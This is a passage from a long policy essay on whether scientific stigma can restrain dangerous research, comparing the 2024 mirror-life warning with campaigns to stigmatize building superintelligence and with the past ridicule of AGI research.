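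The warning may not be the only reason work stopped. The $2.8 million budget for San Diego's share of the grant ended in August 2023, before most of the private discussions and sixteen months before the warning (National Science Foundation, 2019), so some of the work might have ended then anyway. Nobody seems to have counted the groups pursuing mirror life before and after the warning.

In October 2026 RIA Novosti reported that some groups were still working on mirror life. Its examples were Chinese enzymes that can assemble mirror DNA and RNA. The agency said these were not mirror life, so it probably confused making mirror molecules with making a mirror organism. Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, published in July, says that no group is known to be pursuing a mirror organism.

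Nobody seems to have announced plans to keep pursuing mirror organisms, either. The most prominent dissenter, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell structure that makes proteins, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Zhu thinks it could produce useful drugs. He told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that people must distinguish them from mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues did not ask for a ban on mirror ribosomes, so Zhu isn't defying them.

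Other critics doubt that mirror life is dangerous. The biochemist David Perrin told Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion isn't strong and that he worries more about drug-resistant germs. But these critics don't necessarily want to make mirror life, and none has announced a plan to do so.

### What funders and international bodies decided

Some funders have refused to support the goal. Two United Nations bodies have also given their views, WHO in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) and the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in *Mirror Life*.

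| Body | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | October 2025 | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse |
| Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder | November 2025 | Announced that it would not fund research toward mirror organisms |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | By February 2026 | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life |
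| World Health Organization | February 2026 | Warned about mirror life but proposed no moratorium |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | March 2026 | Called for international "red lines" and suggested a global forum to set them |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | By April 2026 | Announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe |

None of these decisions binds a government or a privately funded laboratory. In February 2026 the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies hadn't declared a moratorium even on research aimed directly at mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four leaders include the heads of a Chinese research institute and the European Research Council, is drafting recommendations for governments.

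Scientists agree more about the risks of creating mirror life than about prohibiting research on it. In 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, scientists met there again. No one argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks, according to a report in *Science* quoted in a presentation to the National Academies. But at an October 2025 workshop, only 27% of those polled favoured a prohibition, while 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025).

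### Where to stop, and who decides

Devaraj and Isaacs also helped write one of the main criticisms of the warning they had signed. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria but object that the warning says little about which earlier steps are acceptable. Readers could take it to allow everything up to the point where making the organism is almost trivial, or to forbid anything that might someday help make it. The second reading would stifle biochemistry, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

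The objection is a little unfair, because Adamala and colleagues did name two components that nobody should produce. But those components, a complete genome and a full set of proteins, both come late in the process, and Adamala and colleagues did not say in their warning whether anyone should build the mirror ribosome that Zhu wants to make.

Evans and colleagues propose lines at which researchers would stop and reconsider. They argue that a good line has some moral weight and is one scientists can't cross without noticing. They reject the line between "serious" and other diseases in gene editing because people will always disagree about what is serious. They consider five possible lines for mirror life and suggest that creating a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now. Creating a mirror cell that can't reproduce would also be a clear line, but it comes too late to be much use.

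Evans and colleagues also say such a line could work without a law, because most researchers don't want colleagues to label them "a rogue scientist". This amounts to stigma, and it works only if the line is clear enough for colleagues to tell when someone has crossed it. Their model is the line between editing a patient's own cells and heritable editing, which they say has held for 50 years. He Jiankui crossed it in 2018, though the profession as a whole has kept to it.

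Evans and colleagues don't want limits on research to be set by scientific societies, foundations or "self-appointed groups of scientists and bioethicists", who often assume they know what the public values. They suggest that a body representing society more broadly could make formal recommendations, with experts to connect the public's values to particular experiments.

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contains two replies. In one, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation thinks that Evans and colleagues pay too little attention to people who would want to cause a catastrophe. Such people can't do the basic research themselves, so the scientist thinks legitimate researchers must stop far enough from the goal that nobody could complete the work, even if this means giving up some useful science. In the other, Adamala says that self-regulation worked but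 that her field was lucky. She had concentrated on her own part of the problem and had no training in ecology or medicine, and she wants someone with the right expertise to monitor researchers' work much earlier. Neither reply discusses the public's role.

How far short of a mirror cell researchers should stop depends mostly on how close a mirror ribosome would bring them to making one. Adamala told Ornes that the path from ribosome to cell would be pretty straightforward, while Zhu sees a foundational gap between the two. If Adamala is right, the RAND scientist's argument already applies to ribosomes, but if Zhu is right, a ban would give up possible medicines for little extra safety.

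### Condemnation from inside and outside a field

Scientists who condemn a goal in their own field can say exactly what they object to, as critics within virology did with bird flu research. Adamala and colleagues condemned mirror organisms and defended mirror molecules in the same article. Insiders are also hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile, especially when they give up work they had been excited about. Some of Kempner's respondents treated condemnation as a badge of honour, but none of the critics of the mirror life warning seems to do so.

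But insiders have blind spots. The mirror cell researchers did not look at a danger that chemists had pointed out in 1992 until a funder's biosecurity staff and a geneticist from another field got them to. Insiders are also making decisions about their own work. Campos notes that the Asilomar discussions were mostly technical and left out the people whom the technology would affect. Some of those people soon intervened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at the city's universities for several months in 1976, until a panel of residents agreed that it could go ahead with extra safeguards.

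So outsiders may be better at noticing a danger, and insiders at persuading the people who could cause it. By their own accounts, Adamala and Glass stopped because the evidence frightened them, not because they feared their colleagues, so they were persuaded rather than stigmatized. Stigma would have to deter someone who rejects the evidence and still wants to make a mirror organism, and no such person has come forward.

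### Favourable conditions, for now

Both groups of scientists asked for restraint when conditions unusually favored it. Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. Mirror life would take far more resources, and James Smith, who directs the nonprofit Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. No company was about to sell a product in either case. The people asking included leaders of the field, whose opinion younger scientists had reason to care about. Scientists could also continue related work, since most recombinant DNA experiments stayed open in 1974 and chemists can still make mirror molecules. The WHO thinks chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without any mirror bacteria, which would remove the main practical reason for wanting them.

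These conditions didn't last for recombinant DNA. The methods spread, companies formed, and the experiments led to valuable drugs. Mirror organisms have less to offer, so restraint is more likely to last, but low demand would then explain much of that restraint, as it probably does for human cloning.

It is too early to call the mirror life warning a success. Estimates of how long it would take to create a mirror organism run from 10 to 30 years, so nobody would have made one by December 2026 even without the warning. Scientists can also renounce the goal and still bring it closer, since they continue to make larger mirror molecules and to work on building ordinary cells from scratch. The UN board expects such progress to make a mirror organism cheaper to create and to widen the range of people who might try.

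People will be more likely to ignore the warning when they have a commercial reason to do so. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build completely safe mirror life and says, "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained".

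## How is stigma supposed to stop superintelligence?

AI already has companies like the one Glass imagined. Several leading ones say they intend to build superintelligence and ask the public to trust them to do it safely. These companies have investors and customers, so their opponents can't count on low demand, as opponents of human cloning could. Some opponents hope to stigmatize the goal, but they disagree about how stigma would work and who should bear it.

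### A public backlash

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller entered an essay contest on the chance that someone would develop AGI by 2043. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Miller wrote that the chance depended on how hard the problem was and how much talent and money went into it. He argued that forecasters were too quick to assume the talent and money would keep growing, and he predicted a worldwide moral backlash that could cut off both.

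He expected anger at ordinary AI products to start it. Lawyers, accountants and journalists who lost their jobs to AI would be educated, politically active and free to organize. Deepfake pornography and AI sex partners would disgust Christian conservatives and feminists, and terrorists or stalkers would use AI to hurt people. Generations of stories about dangerous machines had already prepared the public to see such events as one threat.

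Miller thought that once people saw AI work as evil, spouses, landlords and friends would shun the researchers, and most would move to well-paid work elsewhere in computing, such as games or cybersecurity. Investors would leave because disgust spreads by association. If a company such as Microsoft or Google owned a disgraced AI laboratory, the company's shares would fall until it sold or closed the laboratory. Chip suppliers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would drop AI companies to protect their reputations. Governments would find it easier to ban the work, and citizens who thought it evil would report it. In later exchanges he added that police and soldiers won't enforce a ban unless they believe in it.

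Miller did not estimate how large these effects would be. He mainly compared AI with academic fields that have faced stigma for decades, including intelligence research, behaviour genetics and his own. He wrote that researchers in these fields put up with hostile journalists and a lack of funding, and that those who stayed tended to be brave, disagreeable and self-sufficient. He expected many AI researchers to leave quickly because they are used to admiration and lack these traits.

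This comparison supports his case less than it seems to. He told readers that political attacks had crushed these fields' promise, but his essay describes fields that survived with the people who minded disapproval least. If AI followed that pattern, its laboratories would lose the staff most sensitive to disapproval and continue with the rest, whom they could pay far more than a psychology department can.

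The anger may also come too late. Miller expected anger over unemployment to build within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, but Aguirre reported in 2025 that the heads of AI companies thought AGI was achievable within a few years. The anger could also lead to the wrong restrictions. People who hate deepfakes may be satisfied with a ban on them, which would do nothing to stop a laboratory from trying to build superintelligence.

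In 2023 Miller said he was only making a prediction, but by 2025 he was recommending stigma. In a comment on his LessWrong post *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he wrote that regulation and treaties weren't enough, and that people needed to stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI or superintelligence. He called this "the main lever of social power that we have".

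### Norms without a treaty

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, treats stigma as one ordinary measure among many. She thought it odd that people who feared AI would attempt extremely difficult technical solutions but dismiss the idea of slowing the work down. Her proposals include persuading researchers and funders to stop, organizing those who already have doubts, moving money to safer research and limiting the supply of computing power. Where persuasion fails, she suggests payments, negotiation or "public reproof". She also suggests that people "agitate for stigmatization of risky actions", because broad condemnation would affect job choices, company policies and national laws.

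Grace argues that people coordinate all the time without treaties, in reply to the many readers who assumed that slowing AI would take one among all the major powers. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street because it would look strange, though many find them beautiful. People avoid bestiality partly because of the stigma, even if some of them see nothing wrong with it. Norms about acceptable speech can spread even when few people believe in them, because those who don't condemn an offender may be condemned themselves.

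Each example would imply a different campaign against superintelligence. If building it would be bad even for the builder, as eating sand is, accurate information could be enough to deter people. Stigma matters when some people would still expect to gain from building it.

They might expect to gain because they fear a rival will build it first. Grace examines this with a game between two players who each own ten units of value. A player who builds AI gives up one unit and, if the other doesn't build, takes the other's ten. But if either player builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. When that chance is 50%, one player's average results are as follows.

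| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

A player does best here by copying the rival, so two players who trust each other can both stop. If the chance of disaster is only 20%, building is better whatever the rival does, by 5 units if the rival holds back and by 7 if the rival builds.

Grace leaves stigma out of the game, but it would lower the payoff from building. In the 20% case, a disgrace that lowered each builder's payoff by between 5 and 7 units would make copying the best strategy again, and one that lowered it by more than 7 would stop both players. Grace says she made up the numbers, but the game shows that disgrace could change the outcome without being as large as the prize. It could also do harm if only one player felt it, because that player would stop and the rival would build alone.

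Grace has a more modest goal for stigma than Miller does. She thinks a delay of a couple of years might be worthwhile, since it would give researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to change their minds. She was unsure whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, but her tentative guess was yes.

### Precedents and law

Aguirre doesn't expect disapproval alone to stop companies, so he wants legal limits on computing power. He thinks governments could enforce them because one company makes nearly all the advanced chips and another makes the machines that etch them. He finds "political and social will" missing, and expects it to come from intense public education or, failing that, from a serious disaster caused by AI.

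Aguirre's precedents, which include the bioengineering of humans, weapons of mass destruction and eugenics, are meant to show that such will can exist. Some are weaker evidence for stigma than others. The Soviet Union built biological weapons after signing the ban, and low demand probably explains much of the restraint on cloning. But Aguirre needs the precedents only to show that governments sometimes refuse a technology that might have given them an advantage, and Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons does show that. In this plan, stigma would have served its purpose once it had produced a law.

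### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent attempt to turn scattered disapproval into a public norm is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Aguirre is the institute's executive director.

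The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. By late July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's identically worded petition.

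In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement acknowledging that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which didn't require them to change their work. To comply with the 2025 statement, they would have to stop pursuing superintelligence.

The institute says the purpose is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters for stigma because people rarely shun a colleague unless they expect others to do the same. The psychology professors Clark and colleagues surveyed feared ostracism but had little wish to ostracize anyone, so people can badly misjudge their peers. If most AI researchers privately opposed superintelligence but each thought the others approved,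 a public list of names could change what they were willing to say.

The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people who reject the status quo may want anything from light regulation to a total ban. The 64% is the better figure, though the campaign itself released the poll.

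Signing the statement doesn't commit people to shunning anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, says the risk of everyone dying must fall far below its present level, though not to zero. Signatories like these object to building superintelligence under present conditions, whereas for most people the stigma on cloning a child is unconditional. If companies persuade enough scientists that their methods are safe, the objection will lose force, as safety-based objections to gene editing have begun to do.

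### What the disgrace would attach to

The statement condemns a goal and praises other uses of AI, much as Adamala and colleagues condemned mirror organisms and defended mirror molecules. Miller wants to stigmatize people, other critics focus on particular companies, and some members of the public dislike everything to do with AI.

| Target | Example | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The Statement on Superintelligence | Few people, if everyone can tell which work counts |
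| A company | Former allies' attacks on Anthropic | Its safety researchers and staff who make ordinary products |
| A person | Miller's call to stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI | Employees who argue for caution from inside |
| A whole field | The backlash that Miller predicted in 2023 | People who use AI to develop medicines, and most other AI researchers |

Stigma on a goal is the fairest kind but also the hardest to apply. A biologist can't transfer a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus by accident, but a programmer who makes an AI model better at writing code may be improving a product, helping to build superintelligence, or both. Evans and colleagues wanted a line that scientists couldn't cross without noticing, and this one is easy to miss. Aguirre's limits on computing power are partly an answer to this difficulty, because inspectors can measure computing power but not intentions.

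Companies are easier to identify, and in 2026 critics argued most bitterly about Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI didn't take safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that some prominent people in AI safety now see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction.

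Anthropic answers that it has tried to start "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. This is also the best argument against making jobs there shameful, because if a cautious company can pull its competitors toward caution, the people who work for it are doing good. The critics think Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly makes people comfortable with a race it is helping to speed up.

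Hostility to the whole field also has critics. In a June 2026 introduction to an essay by his student Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht complained that otherwise smart people lose their minds when someone praises AI, which he regards as a normal technology. In his introduction to her second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), he says their research found that only a minority of people treat AI as a moral issue, despite the attention that minority gets. She accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. If their finding is right, the general backlash that Miller predicted had not happened by the summer of 2026.

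Grace is less worried about imprecise targets. She argues that people can slow an activity down without understanding it, and that public dislike has held back genetic engineering although few people know how it works. That is probably true, but a stigma on all of AI would give researchers little reason to choose harmless projects over dangerous ones, because both would bring the same disgrace.

### Would the careful leave first?

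The blogger Scott Alexander raised the best-known objection to shaming AI companies in 2022, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He compared AI to a world where oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties. People who feared AI had founded or funded the leading companies, and many of their friends worked there. He argued that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044.

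One reply, from Grace, is that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it matters little whether a careful or a careless builder switches it on. She also built a model in which a careful company does better by putting all its effort into safety, even though this removes any chance of finishing first. In that example, a system whose makers have failed to control it has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the careful company's safety work also protects the rival's system. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. A company that gave up the race but kept publishing safety research might satisfy it, but researchers who resigned in shame and left the field would not.

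Alexander conceded that a long enough delay would change his answer, since thirty extra years might bring much better methods of control. His argument assumed that opponents of reckless AI could agree on which companies were careful, and Adler's remark shows that they no longer do.

His objection is stronger against shaming employees than against shaming investors and suppliers. A chip maker that refused to serve anyone building superintelligence would hold back careful and careless companies alike. Miller's plan includes such refusals, but he expected them to follow public outrage, whereas friends can start shaming employees at any time. Careful employees could therefore quit years before their careless colleagues came under any pressure.

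### Allies, leaders and martyrs

Alexander also feared losing allies. AI companies employ safety teams and give them access to the newest models, and he thought most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work. A campaign against their profession could make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, points out that AI researchers and safety advocates also share a belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia with AI as the most useful tool, so attacks from safety advocates may feel like betrayal.

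Grace rejects the idea that asking for caution betrays AI researchers. They don't want to destroy the world either, and in surveys the median researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. She adds that nobody has a right to endanger everyone else, so safety advocates who object aren't breaking any agreement. She accepts that companies might retaliate, but says people should call that a risk of punishment, not a breach of friendship. Still, shaming everyone at Anthropic could alienate allies such as Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had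 no plan yet.

A critic who debated Miller online argued that a movement can use stigma too early. Calling someone evil makes bystanders choose between accuser and accused, and a small movement will usually lose. Disapproval may deter meat-eaters where most people are vegetarian, but where few are, it makes vegetarians look unpleasant. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that they are the majority, which is the purpose of the Statement on Superintelligence. But a person can tell a pollster that companies should wait and still be happy to have an AI researcher as a neighbour. The critic also noted that people look to experts when they are unsure, and many of the experts work for AI companies.

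He suggested aiming at chief executives, since they make the decisions and outsiders sympathize with them less. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would slow AI considerably, though she admits she has little evidence. But leaders need people to carry out their decisions, and a skilled researcher can find another good job more easily than an executive can abandon a company's main product. Miller answers that ordinary people do most of the work in harmful industries such as tobacco, and that social pressure on them is often the best way to fight those industries. Another critic thought a boycott would work better, because AI developers mostly socialize with one another. Miller replied that people depend too heavily on the big technology companies to boycott them.

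Condemnation can also turn its targets into heroes. Some of Kempner's respondents were proud to be on a list of condemned grants, and disgrace brought attention to at least one gene-editing entrepreneur. Miller's talk at a conservative conference raised a similar problem. One reader objected that he had blamed AI on liberals, and that liberals who heard this might support AI for that reason. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this by having signatories from both parties. Campaigners can have heroes too. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts about his resignation. Miller and Alexander both reject violence, which would give the companies a far more sympathetic martyr than criticism could.

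### Safety researchers inside the companies

The people most exposed to stigma may be those who joined AI companies to make the technology safer. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and most of their friends know the arguments against their employers. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) describes hearing someone at a party joke that a friend had sold out by working at a large AI safety organization, and asks people to stop criticizing those who do safety research at AI companies. When Joe Carlsmith left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model Claude, he published an explanation of his views on such jobs.

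Some critics think the safety jobs are part of the problem, so they don't regard this as spillover. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a company's apparent seriousness about safety helps it recruit idealistic people who then make its systems more powerful. Research on dangerous abilities can also show colleagues how to build them. *Selling out to AI companies is bad* objects more to how these jobs keep people silent. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and people who hope to be hired have a reason not to criticize the company, so the movement loses many of the people who could best explain the danger.

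Coxon's resignation is evidence for both sides. He spoke out only when he left, as the critics would expect, but people listened to him partly because he had spent three years inside. If stigma had kept him from taking the job, fewer people would have listened.

If stigma drives safety researchers out of AI companies, whether that matters depends mostly on where useful safety research can happen. If outsiders can develop methods that companies later adopt, stigma would only move the researchers to universities and nonprofits. If the work requires access to the newest models and colleagues willing to apply the results, their leaving would make the companies' systems less safe but no less powerful.

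## Has disapproval changed what AI researchers do so far?

Arguments about shaming people at AI companies assume that disapproval can change what AI researchers do. The field has already been through one period of disapproval. From the late 1980s to the early 2010s, a computer scientist who admitted to working toward human-level AI risked looking like a crank. The goal was legal, and people generally thought it foolish rather than wicked.

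### How AI lost its good name

AI's founders wanted programs with the general problem-solving abilities of a person. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) describes how researchers later shifted to programs that did one specialized job well. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and sometimes made absurd mistakes, and customers and investors lost interest.

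The historian Thomas Haigh describes the aftermath in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999. Grants became harder to get, which hurt doctoral students and postdocs. But Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers.

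Much of the work continued under other names. Companies rebranded the rules in expert systems as "business logic". Other researchers called their work informatics, knowledge-based systems or computational intelligence. In *The New York Times*, John Markoff (2005) quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying that AI had "continued all along", thanks to researchers' interest and government support. Markoff also reported that at AI's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared people would take them for "wild-eyed dreamers".

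Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, became the basis of today's chatbots. Until recently, their developers mostly called the work machine learning or deep learning. Haigh says this was because the collapse of the 1980s had stigmatized the name "AI", and because neural network specialists felt more comfortable outside the main AI societies, which were full of people who preferred logical rules. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its program committee in 2011, few were interested. So some of the renaming reflected a division between fields rather than stigma.

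These new names protected methods, but the goal of human-level intelligence was harder to protect because any honest description of it sounded foolish. In 1991 the robot builder Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". Brooks (2018) later wrote that he thought this goal had attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. If he was right both times, many researchers had stopped talking about the goal that had drawn them to the field.

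Nils Nilsson thought that concern for respectability had turned his fellow AI researchers toward tools that assist human thought and away from machines that could match it. In a passage that the programmer Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website, Nilsson recalled colleagues saying that after making solid progress they should not "risk losing our respectability".

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a different explanation in MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, a 2009 article about an effort to revive the field's original questions. He said that researchers since the 1980s had concentrated on getting software to market. Specialized programs also worked better than general ones. A young researcher had good reasons to choose them even if nobody laughed at the alternative.

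The ridicule had limits too. In 1995, Nilsson predicted in the field's main magazine that researchers would soon return to building programs with general, humanlike abilities. By contrast, it is hard to imagine a leading biologist recommending cloned babies in a professional magazine.

### A small group keeps the goal

Ben Goertzel began researching human-level AI at 16, but did his doctorate in mathematics because AI departments worked on narrower problems. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he said that until about 2002, trying to interest many other people in the goal had seemed hopeless.

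Around then, Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that this title was too controversial. It implied that everyone else was working on something unreal. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel and Legg made it popular. Scientists who relabel their work usually hide the goal behind a vaguer name, but "AGI" still stated the goal and removed only the insult to colleagues.

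In 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist, held a free, self-funded workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel said he learned there that many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" and even running research projects, but did not discuss them "because of the reputation risk". An annual AGI conference began in 2008. Goertzel also published an article on AGI in the field's main magazine, with co-authors including IBM researchers and prominent AI researchers of an older generation.

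He had recruited the workshop's speakers from his own contacts, so his account shows that hidden AGI researchers existed but not how many there were. He also wanted to raise money for his own projects, and he admits that nobody can tell how the field would have developed without him. Meanwhile, ridicule continued. In 2006 Kassan called the pursuit of artificial intelligence a "futile quest" in *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in *Skeptic* magazine.

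The workshop showed supporters of AGI who had kept quiet that others agreed with them. The Statement on Superintelligence tries to do the same for opponents of superintelligence. A stigma that depends on silence can weaken quickly when people learn that others share their view, especially if few people privately believe in the stigma.

### Private money

Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to develop AGI, according to TIME. He said that he used to bring up AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He wanted colleagues who were comfortable with it, so the ridicule gave him a way to choose them.

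McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis told venture capitalists he would first "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which left them "quite confused". But a company needs only a few investors. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel. Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis, and had said in 2009 that he worried that machine intelligence would transform the world too late.

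Pursuing an unfashionable goal gave DeepMind a commercial advantage. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) he had known that DeepMind would have the field to itself for four or five years. This was partly because American companies were overlooking talented people in London, but ridicule of the goal would also have kept competitors away. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014.

OpenAI began nearly two years later with the same goal. In *Ten years*, a look back at its founding, OpenAI says its founders were "extremely misunderstood". Altman (2025) writes in *Reflections* that few people cared about the project at first, and that most of those who did thought it had no chance.

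Scientists kept dismissing the goal of human-level AI well after investors had stopped. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. He says Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who led the revival of neural networks, both thought he was "pretty crazy". They changed their minds only in 2023, nine years after Google bought DeepMind.

### Did the ridicule delay AGI?

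The ridicule clearly changed careers. Goertzel studied mathematics instead of AI, other researchers hid their ambitions, and some presumably never started. It is less clear that human-level AI would have come much sooner without the ridicule, because nobody had the equipment. Haigh stresses that neural networks needed vast amounts of data and computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network that ran on graphics chips that were not available in 1990.

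There is some evidence that disapproval delayed AI research, though the disapproval was of a method more than a goal. Computer scientists in the late 1970s considered neural networks discredited, partly because a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown the limits of simple ones. Haigh cites the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2009 summer project at Microsoft, where Hinton and two graduate students used neural networks to transcribe speech. Within months they matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Speech researchers could apparently have switched to neural networks a few years earlier if they had taken them seriously.

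The people who improved neural networks mostly weren't trying to build AGI, or at least didn't say so. They wanted computers to read handwritten digits, recognize speech and label pictures. Ridiculing AGI did little to discourage these projects, which later made AGI look feasible. Work on mirror molecules could bring mirror organisms closer in the same way.

The delay was therefore probably a few years at most, and there may have been none. The pursuit of AGI moved out of universities, but ridicule may not have been the main reason. Altman writes that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Few universities could have supplied that much, even if their professors had admired the goal. Ridicule better explains why the pursuit moved so early. DeepMind needed only a few million pounds at that stage, and two of its three founders were university researchers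 who, without the ridicule, might have asked a research council for the money.

### Being laughed at and being blamed

Ridicule and moral blame both make colleagues keep away, but a researcher whom colleagues call foolish can prove them wrong by succeeding, and may become rich and famous for it. Altman writes that talk of superintelligence sounds "somewhat crazy" and adds, "we've been there before and we're OK with being there again". Having been ridiculed before, he can treat new ridicule as a sign that he is early.

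A researcher whom colleagues call reckless gains less from success than one they ridicule. If superintelligence is dangerous, building it would confirm the accusation. Success can sometimes reduce moral blame. Healthy babies helped make IVF respectable, and He Jiankui hoped the babies whose genes he edited would do the same for gene editing. But blame gives outsiders a reason to interfere, while ridicule doesn't, because people don't bother to ban a project they expect to fail.

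Ridicule can also weaken moral blame, because people rarely feel ashamed of helping with something they think is impossible. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compares warnings about superintelligence to a bioethics conference talk about fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, which would get the speaker laughed out of the room. He wrote this after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, published a book arguing that it would kill everyone. Newport's ridicule targets the people who warn about superintelligence and indirectly reassures those pursuing it.

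One commenter replied that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning dinosaurs, and the field's founders thought the animals could cause human extinction, people should certainly discuss fences. Newport had also argued that the best coding models struggled to write anything beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

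Scientists had similar doubts about feasibility. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* summarizes a May 2025 *New York Times* report that described a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought current methods unlikely to lead to AGI. As such doubts fade, more researchers will have to decide whether the goal is wrong, and the years of ridicule provide little evidence of how they will decide.

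### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

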